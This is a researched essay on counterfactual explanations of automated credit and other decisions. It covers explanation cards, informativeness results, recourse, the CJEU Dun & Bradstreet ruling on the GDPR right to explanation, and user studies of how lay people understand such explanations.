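| Stability around the input | Everyone in some box around the applicant gets a refusal now, and an approval after making the same change | f(z) < t ≤ f(z + (x′ − x)) for every z with l < z < u, where l < x < u |

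Here λeⱼ adds λ to feature j and leaves the other features unchanged. The letter z stands for any person's data, and l and u list each feature's lower and upper limits, which together form a box. Günther and colleagues define monotonicity for any set of approved cases that includes the counterfactual, and the table gives the simplest version.

### A boundary that breaks all three assumptions

Suppose the bank's model ignores income and decides by this table.

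| Balance | Under 31 | Aged 31 to 33 | 34 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $13,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| $13,000 to $19,999 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| $20,000 and over | approve | refuse | approve |

The bank's advice is correct, because a 32-year-old with $14,000 gets the loan. But the bank refuses the applicant if she inherits money and reapplies at 32 with $20,000, so monotonicity fails at λ = 6,000. It also refuses her if she saves for two years and reapplies at 34 with $14,000. The same advice would not work for a 30-year-old with $4,000, or for a 32-year-old with $2,500, who would end up with $12,500.

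Both stability conditions formally hold in this example, because each requires only that some box exists, however small. The counterfactual is stable for ages 31 to 33 and balances from $13,000 to $19,999. Her plan fails because after two years she is outside that box, so she needs to know how large the box is, not only that it exists.

If approvals in the middle column started at exactly $14,000, no box would be small enough to exclude refusals, since the bank would refuse a 32-year-old who was one dollar short. Any minimal counterfactual has this weakness when the features vary continuously, because it lies on the decision boundary, right next to refusals. A bank that wants to give stable advice therefore has to ask for a little more than the minimum.

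Real models can also behave this way. Günther and colleagues show a counterfactual for a random forest, which combines many decision trees (here 20), trained to predict income from Californian survey data. The counterfactual lacks all three properties, and working more hours than it specifies makes the prediction unfavourable again. They grant that a bank might be unlikely to use such a model, but an applicant cannot check. Sokol and Flach's German decision tree had the same fault, since it would have approved a loan of 663 or 883 but not 836.

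### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that people who provide a counterfactual add a card stating where it holds. They made such a card for a decision tree trained on *South German Credit*, the corrected version of the German loan data.

The card gives the refusal and the advice to the applicant, who has no savings, to open a savings account and put 100 German marks in it. According to the card, this advice remains valid as long as he has more than 100 marks in savings and does not open a checking account. His housing and any other loans make no difference. It also includes a warning that other changes, such as a new job or more dependants, may alter the decision. The card ends with a description of similar applicants who get the same refusal and advice: those under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

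The condition about the checking account is the most useful part of the card, because many people would open both accounts on the same visit to the bank, and the bare counterfactual contains no warning about that.

To produce the card, Günther and colleagues used the program DiCE to find a counterfactual, then looked up the leaf of the tree that contained it. The questions on the path to that leaf set the limits of the box. For stability around the input, they moved this box back by the advised change and kept the part that overlapped the applicant's own leaf. In the invented table, moving the approved balances of $13,000 to $19,999 back by $10,000 gives $3,000 to $9,999. The bank refuses everyone in that range, so all 31- to 33-year-olds with such balances can use the advice to save $10,000 more.

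A second card, for the income data, concerns someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. According to the card, a master's degree and 32 hours would change the prediction to a high income, but only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's. Working more than 32 hours would therefore keep the high-income prediction, but a doctorate might not.

The cards are less useful because they include warnings about changes that may be harmless. Each box covers a single leaf, and a neighbouring leaf may also lead to an approval. The German card carries a warning that a new job "may alter the loan decision", but the applicant cannot tell whether it would lose him the loan. The bank could run the model on the most likely changes, such as one more child or two more years of age, and print the results.

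Günther and colleagues computed boxes only for single decision trees, where the limits are easy to read off. They used the random forest only to illustrate the problem, and they don't show how to make a card for a random forest or a neural network. They left user studies to future work, so they haven't tested whether applicants make these three assumptions about such advice or whether the cards correct them. The suggestion that cards could help companies meet their duties under the EU's AI Act is also untested.

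### What a counterfactual says about a complex model

The case for cards rests partly on a mathematical result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which examines how much an explanation reveals about a model beyond the prediction itself.

Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank's score is a continuous function, one that never jumps. Her score rules out every function that would have scored her differently. The counterfactual rules out every function that would refuse her at $14,000. The 2025 paper calls an explanation informative if the functions still possible after it are less flexible, as a group, than those possible before it.

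To measure flexibility, pick n other people at random and toss a coin for each, with heads for approval and tails for refusal. Then find the function in the group that best matches the coins. Its average success over many rounds is the group's Rademacher complexity, written Rₙ, and an explanation is informative if

Rₙ(functions that fit the score and the explanation) < Rₙ(functions that fit the score)

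If the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual doesn't limit how it might treat other people. If we flip a coin to approve or refuse each of 100 other people, some continuous function will match all 100 results while still giving the applicant her actual score and approving her at $14,000. The same is true of decision trees of unlimited depth. The applicant learns how the model would treat her at 32 with $14,000, but not how it would treat her at 34 or how it would treat anyone else.

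Explanations become informative when the model is simple enough. A tree with at most three questions on any path has at most eight leaves. The applicant's refusal takes up one leaf and the counterfactual another, so the counterfactual reduces the number left to match the coins from seven to six. With ten questions, the number only falls from 1,023 to 1,022, so an explanation can be informative in this sense and still reveal very little. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation gives.

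A limit on how steeply the score can change also helps. If the score can change by at most 0.1 for every $1,000, and the counterfactual scores 0.3 above the threshold, the bank will also approve any balance within $3,000 of the one in the counterfactual. The applicant needs to know the counterfactual's score to work this out.

A counterfactual is informative even for very complex models if the bank can guarantee that it is the nearest one, because the model must then refuse anyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. But finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for many kinds of model, and Günther and colleagues note that practical software only searches for a close one.

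The later paper proves that a box of the kind printed on a card also makes a counterfactual informative for continuous functions. The coins may come up tails for people inside the box, but no remaining function can refuse them. Monotonicity from the counterfactual alone isn't enough, because it guarantees approval only for people who match the applicant exactly in everything except, say, their balance. A random draw from a continuous distribution will almost never pick such a person.

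That last case shows that the definition doesn't always match what an applicant needs. Someone about to inherit an unknown sum would be glad to hear that any balance above $14,000 is enough, even though this is uninformative under the definition. Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary condition for a good explanation, which seems too strong here.

They also conclude that current methods are hard to defend in regulation and other high-stakes uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. How far this applies to a lender depends on what the applicant knows about the lender's model. An applicant who knows the lender uses a short points table can infer a lot from one counterfactual. Most applicants don't know what kind of model refused them, and lenders could fix much of this problem by telling them.

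### Changing a feature in real life

A card shows the applicant where the advice holds, but she still has to carry it out. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that counterfactuals assume too much about what people can change and what they would have to give up to change it.

In one example, a lender looks at income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise at his current job, both figures go up, and a smaller raise than the lender asked for may be enough. The advice mentions only income, so he may not know that changing jobs is risky. A card can include this warning, as the German one does.

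The burden a change puts on the applicant is harder to deal with. The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance measure, which usually reflects how much each feature varies in the data. Barocas and colleagues point out that this has little to do with effort. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The burden also varies from person to person and includes effects that no lender's model records. For example, an applicant who needs a job with better health insurance shouldn't stay in his current one just to build up his length of employment.

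The lender could offer several different counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, as Wachter and colleagues had already suggested. It could also provide an online tool that lets people try out changes. Barocas and colleagues think these are the most promising approaches, but both reveal more of the model, and lenders that want to keep it secret will resist them. The lender could instead collect enough information about the applicant's health, family and plans to choose a counterfactual for her. This would invade her privacy in order to respect her autonomy, and nothing obliges a lender to use the information in her interest.

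Barocas and colleagues also object that a loan decision is rarely just yes or no, because the lender also sets an interest rate. An applicant who is told how to qualify for an expensive loan may never learn what a cheaper one would have required, and the lender can choose to explain whichever loan earns it more. They suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and perhaps have a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, as lawyers do for their clients. They support these points with invented examples, not data on how often such advice fails. They call for research on what people do with explanations and which steps worked for earlier applicants.

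### When one change causes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that counterfactuals show people what needs to be different but not what to do to get there. They propose searching for the smallest set of actions that, together with their effects, leads to an approval. This search needs a causal model of how the applicant's features influence one another.

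The invented lender from the first section shows the difference. Its formula gives two points for every €10,000 of income and one point for every €1,000 of savings. The applicant had 5 points and needed 10. Her nearest counterfactual was €5,000 more in savings, at a distance of 1.25.

Now suppose that for every extra €10,000 she earns, she saves another €3,000. Earning €10,000 more adds two points directly and three through her savings, which brings her to 10 points. The distance is 1 if we count only the change she has to make herself. The best action is therefore to earn more, even though the nearest counterfactual was to save more.

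| Approach | Advice | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | Save €5,000 more | 1.25 |
| Smallest action, with its effects | Earn €10,000 more | 1 |

The causal advice can fail if the causal model is wrong. If she actually saves just €1,000 of each extra €10,000, her score reaches 8 and the lender refuses her again. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. It also describes a method that needs only a graph of which features affect which, without the equations. That method finds actions that are likely to work but does not guarantee them.

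Lenders rarely have a causal model of their customers' lives, so advice that is likely but not certain to work is probably the most an applicant can expect. Wachter and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy: calculating changes that go together, such as a new career and a new income, as a single step. This works for a few obvious combinations, but someone still has to know which changes go together.

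### When the bank retrains its model

The applicant with $4,000 needs two years to save the money, and lenders routinely retrain their models, so the model may change before she finishes. Barocas and colleagues mention recessions as one reason for retraining. Explanations can create another by changing how borrowers behave. If thousands of people open a savings account with 100 marks because a bank told them to, having one will predict repayment less well, and the next model may give it less weight. A card doesn't protect the applicant against this, because it describes the model that the bank used when it refused her.

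According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the bank had since replaced its model. This would move the risk from the applicant to the bank, which might have to lend during a recession on terms it had set in better times. The bank would probably want an expiry date, and it would have to say which other changes cancel the promise. A card already lists some of those conditions, so it could serve as a draft of the contract.

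### Advice without the reason

Even advice that works may not explain why the bank refused the applicant. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a 65-year-old man whose loan application fails. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger. He would also have got it if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. They stipulate that his age counted most in the decision and that the counterfactual about age is the closer one to his actual situation.

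If a bank refuses a loan applicant mainly because of his age, a system that gives only actionable advice will tell him about his debt and income instead. He may then spend years paying off the debt without learning why he was refused, and he has no reason to ask whether the bank is allowed to treat age this way. Barocas and colleagues have a similar worry about race. They think advice limited to what is easy to change could persuade people that a decision was under their control when it wasn't.

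Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say that such advice also shifts responsibility onto the person who receives it. They draw an analogy with a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. The fire might have spread less if the tenants had kept no books along the walls and had installed indoor fountains, but a landlord who explained the fire this way would be hiding his own fault.

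A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, which lets a company pick whichever suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a publishable result. They urge researchers who develop these methods to register in advance their assumptions and how they will generate counterfactuals, and then to stick to that plan. A developer can also build a model that treats people unequally but gives explanations that look even-handed.

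Any true counterfactual arguably gives some understanding, since the 65-year-old does learn that debt and income matter. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that understanding a decision means grasping its core reasons, and that a minor reason can leave a person with the wrong picture. They don't say how to identify the core reasons, and they concede that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for finding them. Choosing the nearest counterfactual works in their example only because they stipulate that it contains the most important feature. It would fail for the invented lender, whose nearest counterfactual leaves out defaults.

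They want banks to keep giving practical advice, but to call it a recommendation instead of an explanation, and to give the reason for the refusal as well. A bank could start by running its search twice, once with every feature free to change and once with only the ones the applicant can act on. The 65-year-old would then learn from the first search that his age affected the decision, and from the second what he could change about his debt and income.

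## The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

When a company in the EU refuses a customer because of an automated score, data protection law entitles the customer to an explanation. The leading case on what that explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit assessments, had scored her by computer and found her not creditworthy enough.

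CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The firm argued that anything beyond what she already had was protected as a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The firm had told CK only that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

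The firm disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the firm owed her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert's minimum was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
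- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the firm gave CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the firm to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the information was true. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, how much of this the GDPR requires.

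### Procedure and principles

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers had long disagreed over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the argument that it does not, because the duties to inform concern a system's general logic and the only passage that mentions an explanation is a recital, which is introductory and not legally binding. In 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued against such a right and, with Russell, had proposed counterfactual explanations as something companies could offer anyway.

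On 27 February 2025 the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Article 22(3) lets a person ask for human intervention, express her view and contest the decision, and the judges reasoned that she cannot do this properly unless she understands why the decision was made. However complex its system, the company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she understands which of her data it used. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a description of every step of the calculation.

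The word "actually" helps CK because it means the firm has to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the favourable one she received.

The Court then came close to recommending a counterfactual. For profiling like CK's, it wrote, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the outcome. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is worded slightly differently, stating that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Neither version requires the company to provide this information. On the most natural reading, describing the effect of a variation is one acceptable way to be clear, and the company must still describe its procedure and principles.

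The passage doesn't specify a method either. A statement such as "With an address in another district, you would have got the contract" fits it, but so does a table showing how the score changes as each item changes. The Court also didn't settle who chooses the variation, so a firm could pick the one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn about this practice, known as explanation hacking.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, went further than the judges and proposed that companies disclose their criteria and the weight of each, in enough detail for a person to verify a causal link between the method and the result. The judges did not adopt either requirement in those terms. A counterfactual alone would satisfy neither, because it contains no weights and a customer cannot check it against the model.

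### Trade secrets

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data where access would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

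The Vienna court had pointed out that, under this procedure, CK may be unable to check the explanation herself if she cannot see the details. Richard de la Tour expected few such conflicts, because companies don't have to disclose their algorithms. A single counterfactual should cause even fewer, since it reveals little about the model.

But an authority that holds the formula can run the changed data and confirm that the counterfactual is valid, which CK can't do. That check matters here because the firm's earlier information seems to have been wrong. A company that claims no secret and sends a short counterfactual will not trigger this procedure, so someone would have to ask the authority to use its general power to demand information.

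### After the judgment

The Court of Justice does not decide the dispute itself, so CK's case went back to Vienna. No later ruling in the case appears to have been published. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association that represents credit agencies within two weeks of the judgment to draw attention to it.

Much of the litigation since then has been about whether anyone made an automated decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Credit agencies often do not know, or do not admit, that their customers rely on scores this heavily. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, one agency denied making automated decisions, and an Austrian court disagreed.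 In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court went further and presumed that a company relies on a score it pays for, unless someone shows otherwise.

A decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025) holds that a credit agency failed to inform a man properly and also violated his right not to be subject to automated decisions by calculating and passing on his "RiskIndicator".

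Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. In June 2026 it confirmed that the right requires an actual automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and that a score's potential to harm someone is not enough. Someone who wants to know how her score works before she applies for anything therefore seems to have no claim under this provision.

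### Other rules on explaining refusals

The GDPR is one of several laws under which a refused applicant can ask for reasons.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with such effects, based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
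| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, plus human intervention and a review |
| US Regulation B | A refusal of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons |

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) concludes that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the GDPR probably displaces it for other fully automated decisions too, so Article 86 would apply mainly to decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help.

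The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments have moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its original date may still hold, but a company could argue that the right has little effect until those duties apply.

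The credit rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) on the blog SmarterArticles. They cover assessments in which a human also takes part, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve each score. They would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is a continuing service, not a loan.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons, and saying that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. A reason can be as brief as "length of residence". This identifies a factor that counted against her but, unlike a counterfactual, does not show how much longer she would have needed to live at her address.

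### What CK could have checked

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that an address in a neighbouring district would have got her the contract. If she lived in that district, she would know that the firm's record was wrong, but the same statement would not reveal an error in her date of birth. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes this point with a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She discovers the mistake only if the counterfactual happens to mention that ratio. Showing people their records and asking them to check for errors is easier. The Court of Justice also treated checking one's data as a separate matter, covered by the general right of access in Article 15.

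It is harder to find out whether a decision depended on a forbidden factor. The expert's examples of the data behind CK's score included her sex. If the firm admitted that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract, she would have a strong reason to demand a review. Huang and Grote argue that such a statement should be enough even if a smaller change, such as a different address, would also have reversed the decision. But if the firm told her only about the address, she wouldn't know whether her sex had mattered.

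One test per factor isn't enough either. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that rejects someone who would still have failed as a man, or as a white person, but would have succeeded as a white man. With n factors and one alternative value for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is seven for three factors and 1,023 for ten. Even if every combination is tested, an address could act as a proxy for ethnic origin.

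People can also dispute what a factor means. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on a personality test and lost the chance of several low-skilled service jobs. For a discrimination claim, he needed to show that his illness caused the test result and that it had no bearing on the work. A counterfactual could show neither, though it could show that a better result would have got him an interview.

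CK's most obvious complaint was that the score was simply wrong about her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what a counterfactual can prove here. Let d̂(x) be the model's decision for a person with data x, and let d(x) be the decision that the true odds of payment would justify, given those data and the company's own threshold. If x is CK and x′ is a nearly identical woman in the next district, the counterfactual establishes that

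d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x′)

CK might reasonably say that two people so alike deserve the same decision, d(x) = d(x′). If she is right, the model made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been accepting the other woman. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual can at most reveal an error somewhere near the person, which is a reason to look further but not to reverse her refusal. Even that depends on her intuition being correct, and similar people sometimes deserve different decisions. For example, an 18-year-old can legally take out a loan that a 17-year-old cannot.

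A counterfactual can be more useful to someone who knows why the model's pattern doesn't fit him. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is sensible in general. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron, and he can use the counterfactual to argue that the prediction is wrong for him. He can do this only because he knows about iron, fatigue and his own condition.

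### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence they think should persuade a company by its own standards. One is proof that the company used wrong data, together with a rerun showing that the correct data change the decision. Another is relevant information the model never considered, which for CK might be years of phone bills paid on time.

They also want companies to disclose how often equally good models disagree about a person. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but differ on individuals. Suppose a firm trained 100 such models and 30 accepted CK while 70 refused her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. In general,

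P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that accept, share that refuse)

This assumes that her data are correct and that the firm has no good reason to prefer one model. The bound is also weaker grounds for reversal than it looks, because it applies to a model picked at random, not to the refusal she received. If the 70 models that refused her are right, her refusal was correct. Still, a firm that knew about a 70–30 split would find it hard to defend refusing her without reviewing her case.

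Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all this evidence, partly because Article 22 lets them express their point of view. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment doesn't go that far, since it neither mentions comparing models nor obliges a firm to answer a customer's own what-if questions.

Both groups of researchers favour letting customers ask their own what-if questions. CK could have asked what would have happened if she had been a man, or had lived elsewhere, instead of accepting whichever variation the firm chose. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. They would also provide a case worker to help people decide what to ask. This would be expensive, and they do not say how much cost is reasonable.

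Górski thinks better technical explanations don't address the real problem. He calls them a "regulatory fiction" when a company formally complies but its customer learns nothing useful, and he wants companies to give a legal justification for the decision as well. Dun & Bradstreet would then have to justify using an address or date of birth to judge whether someone can pay €10 a month. For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, which provides a standard for that justification. A counterfactual can help show that a lender used other information, but the lender still has to explain why it was entitled to use it.

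## Experiments with lay people

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires companies to explain automated decisions intelligibly. Counterfactuals are popular largely because they are believed to be easy for lay people to understand. This belief draws on Miller's argument that people explain events by contrasting them with alternatives, but researchers have seldom tested it. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, in which only 21% of the papers included any test with users and about 7% tested specific properties of the method they proposed.

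The tests also measure different things. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, because researchers only have to ask people whether they liked an explanation. To measure understanding, researchers have to test whether people can predict what the system will do in new cases. Finding out whether people trust a system when they should is harder still, because it requires a system that is sometimes wrong. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

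### The SafeLimit app

Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to try a simulated app called SafeLimit. The app uses a person's sex, weight, units of alcohol, minutes spent drinking, and whether their stomach is full or empty to judge whether they are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the Widmark equation, a common way to estimate blood alcohol.

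In the first half of the experiment, participants saw the details of 40 people one at a time, guessed the app's verdict on each, and then saw the right answer. One group also got a counterfactual, for example that Sarah, who was over the limit after 4 units, would have been under it after 3. A second group got a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." The control group read only that John was over the limit. In the second half, everyone predicted the verdicts for 40 new people without seeing any answers or explanations. They then completed two questionnaires, rating eight statements about their satisfaction and eight about their trust from 1 to 5.

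| Group | People | Correct predictions, both halves | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Random guessing would get about half the verdicts right, so no group learned to predict the app's verdicts well. The counterfactual group beat the control group by about two cases in 40, a small but statistically significant difference. The causal group did not differ significantly from either. It differed from the counterfactual group by less than one case in 40, and Warren and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a real difference this small.

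The control group also saw 40 correct answers, so these figures measure what explanations add when people also get a lot of practice. A refused loan applicant usually gets only one decision and one explanation.

The groups differed more clearly in their questionnaire answers. People who got counterfactuals were significantly more satisfied and more trusting than people who got causal explanations, even though they were not significantly better at predicting the app's output. But their ratings were not significantly higher than the control group's, so the results don't quite show that counterfactuals make people feel better about a system without teaching them how it works, as Warren and colleagues worry some explanations do. The low ratings for causal explanations are more surprising. Warren and colleagues suggest that participants learned nothing new from these, since John's 4 units were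 already on the screen, whereas a counterfactual adds a second value to compare.

The trust scores, which are based on statements such as "I am confident in the app", don't show whether the trust was deserved. A participant's prediction counted as correct when it matched SafeLimit's, so the app was always right by design and trusting it more was never a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether counterfactuals help people notice a bad decision.

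Participants also did better on questions about sex and stomach than on questions about weight, units or time, and they improved between the halves only on those two features. This was true whichever explanation they had received. Sex and stomach each had two possible values in the experiment, while drinking time had 60. Warren and colleagues conclude that when two counterfactuals lead to the same outcome, a program should prefer the one about categories. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds two experiments, with 136 and 211 people, and reports the same overall pattern. It also proposes a method for generating counterfactuals about categories.

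This advice is hard to apply to loans because the things an applicant can change, such as savings and debt, are mostly amounts. A lender could tell her to move her credit score "from bad to good", an example Warren and colleagues use, but she would still need to know what score counts as good.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

People already know something about alcohol, which may have helped them with SafeLimit more than the explanations did. Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin tested this by giving 177 people either SafeLimit or an invented app called ChemSafe, which judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with different labels, such as pH instead of units of alcohol. Participants rated 16 explanations and then predicted 16 new verdicts.

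Participants predicted 66% of the AI's decisions correctly for alcohol but only 56% for chemicals. In both subjects, they rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better after reading them. This confirms the mismatch that Warren and colleagues had found, even though participants now judged each explanation as they read it instead of filling in a questionnaire at the end. Most loan applicants probably know more about lending than the participants knew about chemicals, but less than they knew about alcohol. Applicants know that a higher income helps, but not how a lender weighs it against three years in the same job.

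In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical, if the details on the screen were their own. This time the counterfactual group made more decisions that agreed with the app than the causal group did. The advantage came entirely from cases that the app classified as safe. When the app's verdict was "over the limit" or "unsafe", people who had read causal explanations agreed with it more often.

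The psychologists suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. The bad outcome appears in the counterfactual explanation when someone is safe to drive ("he would have been over the limit on an empty stomach") and in the causal explanation when he isn't. If they are right, a refused loan applicant gets the weaker kind of counterfactual, because hers describes an approval.

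A simpler possible explanation is that counterfactuals just made people more willing to drive. Those people would then be right more often about safe cases and wrong more often about unsafe ones, which is the pattern the experiment found. Byrne (2024), in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, says that counterfactuals can influence people's choices between safe and risky options. Greater willingness can't fully explain the result, because the counterfactual group was also more accurate overall, but it makes the result weak evidence that counterfactuals improve people's decisions.

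### When the system is wrong

The Dublin psychologists also reversed every verdict and explanation and repeated both experiments with 184 and 186 new participants. People in the alcohol groups noticed the errors and rated the explanations as unhelpful. They correctly predicted only 42% of the app's verdicts, because they relied on what they already knew. People in the chemical groups predicted 52% and rated the explanations as more helpful than the alcohol groups did. Counterfactual explanations were no better than causal ones at exposing the errors.

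ChemSafe is fictional, so nobody could have known that its verdicts had been reversed. But someone facing an unfamiliar credit model is in roughly the same position. The explanation "approved with fewer credit accounts" sounds wrong only to a person who already has an idea of how credit accounts should affect approval.

A Dutch team tested a more realistic app, a fictional system whose advice was not always wrong. It advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The participants were 45 healthy adults in three groups. One group got a contrastive rule, which gave the threshold separating the system's advice from the alternative. Another got an example from the past, and the third got no explanation.

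The team gave the system slightly wrong thresholds. For example, a higher dose was correct whenever the temperature was above 26°C, but the system advised one because of heat only above 31°C. Participants first worked through 18 practice cases, six of them with wrong advice, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice but without that feedback.

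Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to more correct decisions than no explanation at all. This is especially disappointing for the contrastive rules, because someone who had learned in practice that 28°C requires a higher dose, and then read that the system's cutoff was 31°C, had the information she needed to overrule the system's advice.

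In an experiment with 45 other people, the contrastive rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided the advice. According to Warren and colleagues, these participants also believed they understood the system better, but they could not predict its advice any better than people without explanations.

These groups were small, and a contrastive rule is similar to a counterfactual but not identical. The experiment is still the most worrying result here because it measures whether people rely on a system when they should. However, Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which explaining how a changed input would alter the outcome helped people spot unfairness in individual cases. People may find it easier to see that a decision depended on race than that a threshold is five degrees too high.

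### Closest or plausible?

Computer scientists often assume that a counterfactual is more useful if it is plausible, meaning that it resembles real data. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with a game called the Alien Zoo. Players feed a pack of aliens with up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks depending on the mixture. They aren't told the rule, which is that plant 2 makes the pack grow only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

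The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group got the closest counterfactual, meaning the smallest change that would have helped, while the other got the closest one that appeared in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to learn more, because its examples would represent the data more accurately.

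Instead, among the 74 players Kuhl and colleagues analysed, those given the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds than those given plausible ones. Each round multiplies the pack by a number between 0 and 2, so small differences in feeding can build up, which may be why the gap appeared late. The researchers had excluded 26 other players for inattention or careless answers, 16 from the plausible group and 10 from the closest group, which makes the result somewhat less certain.

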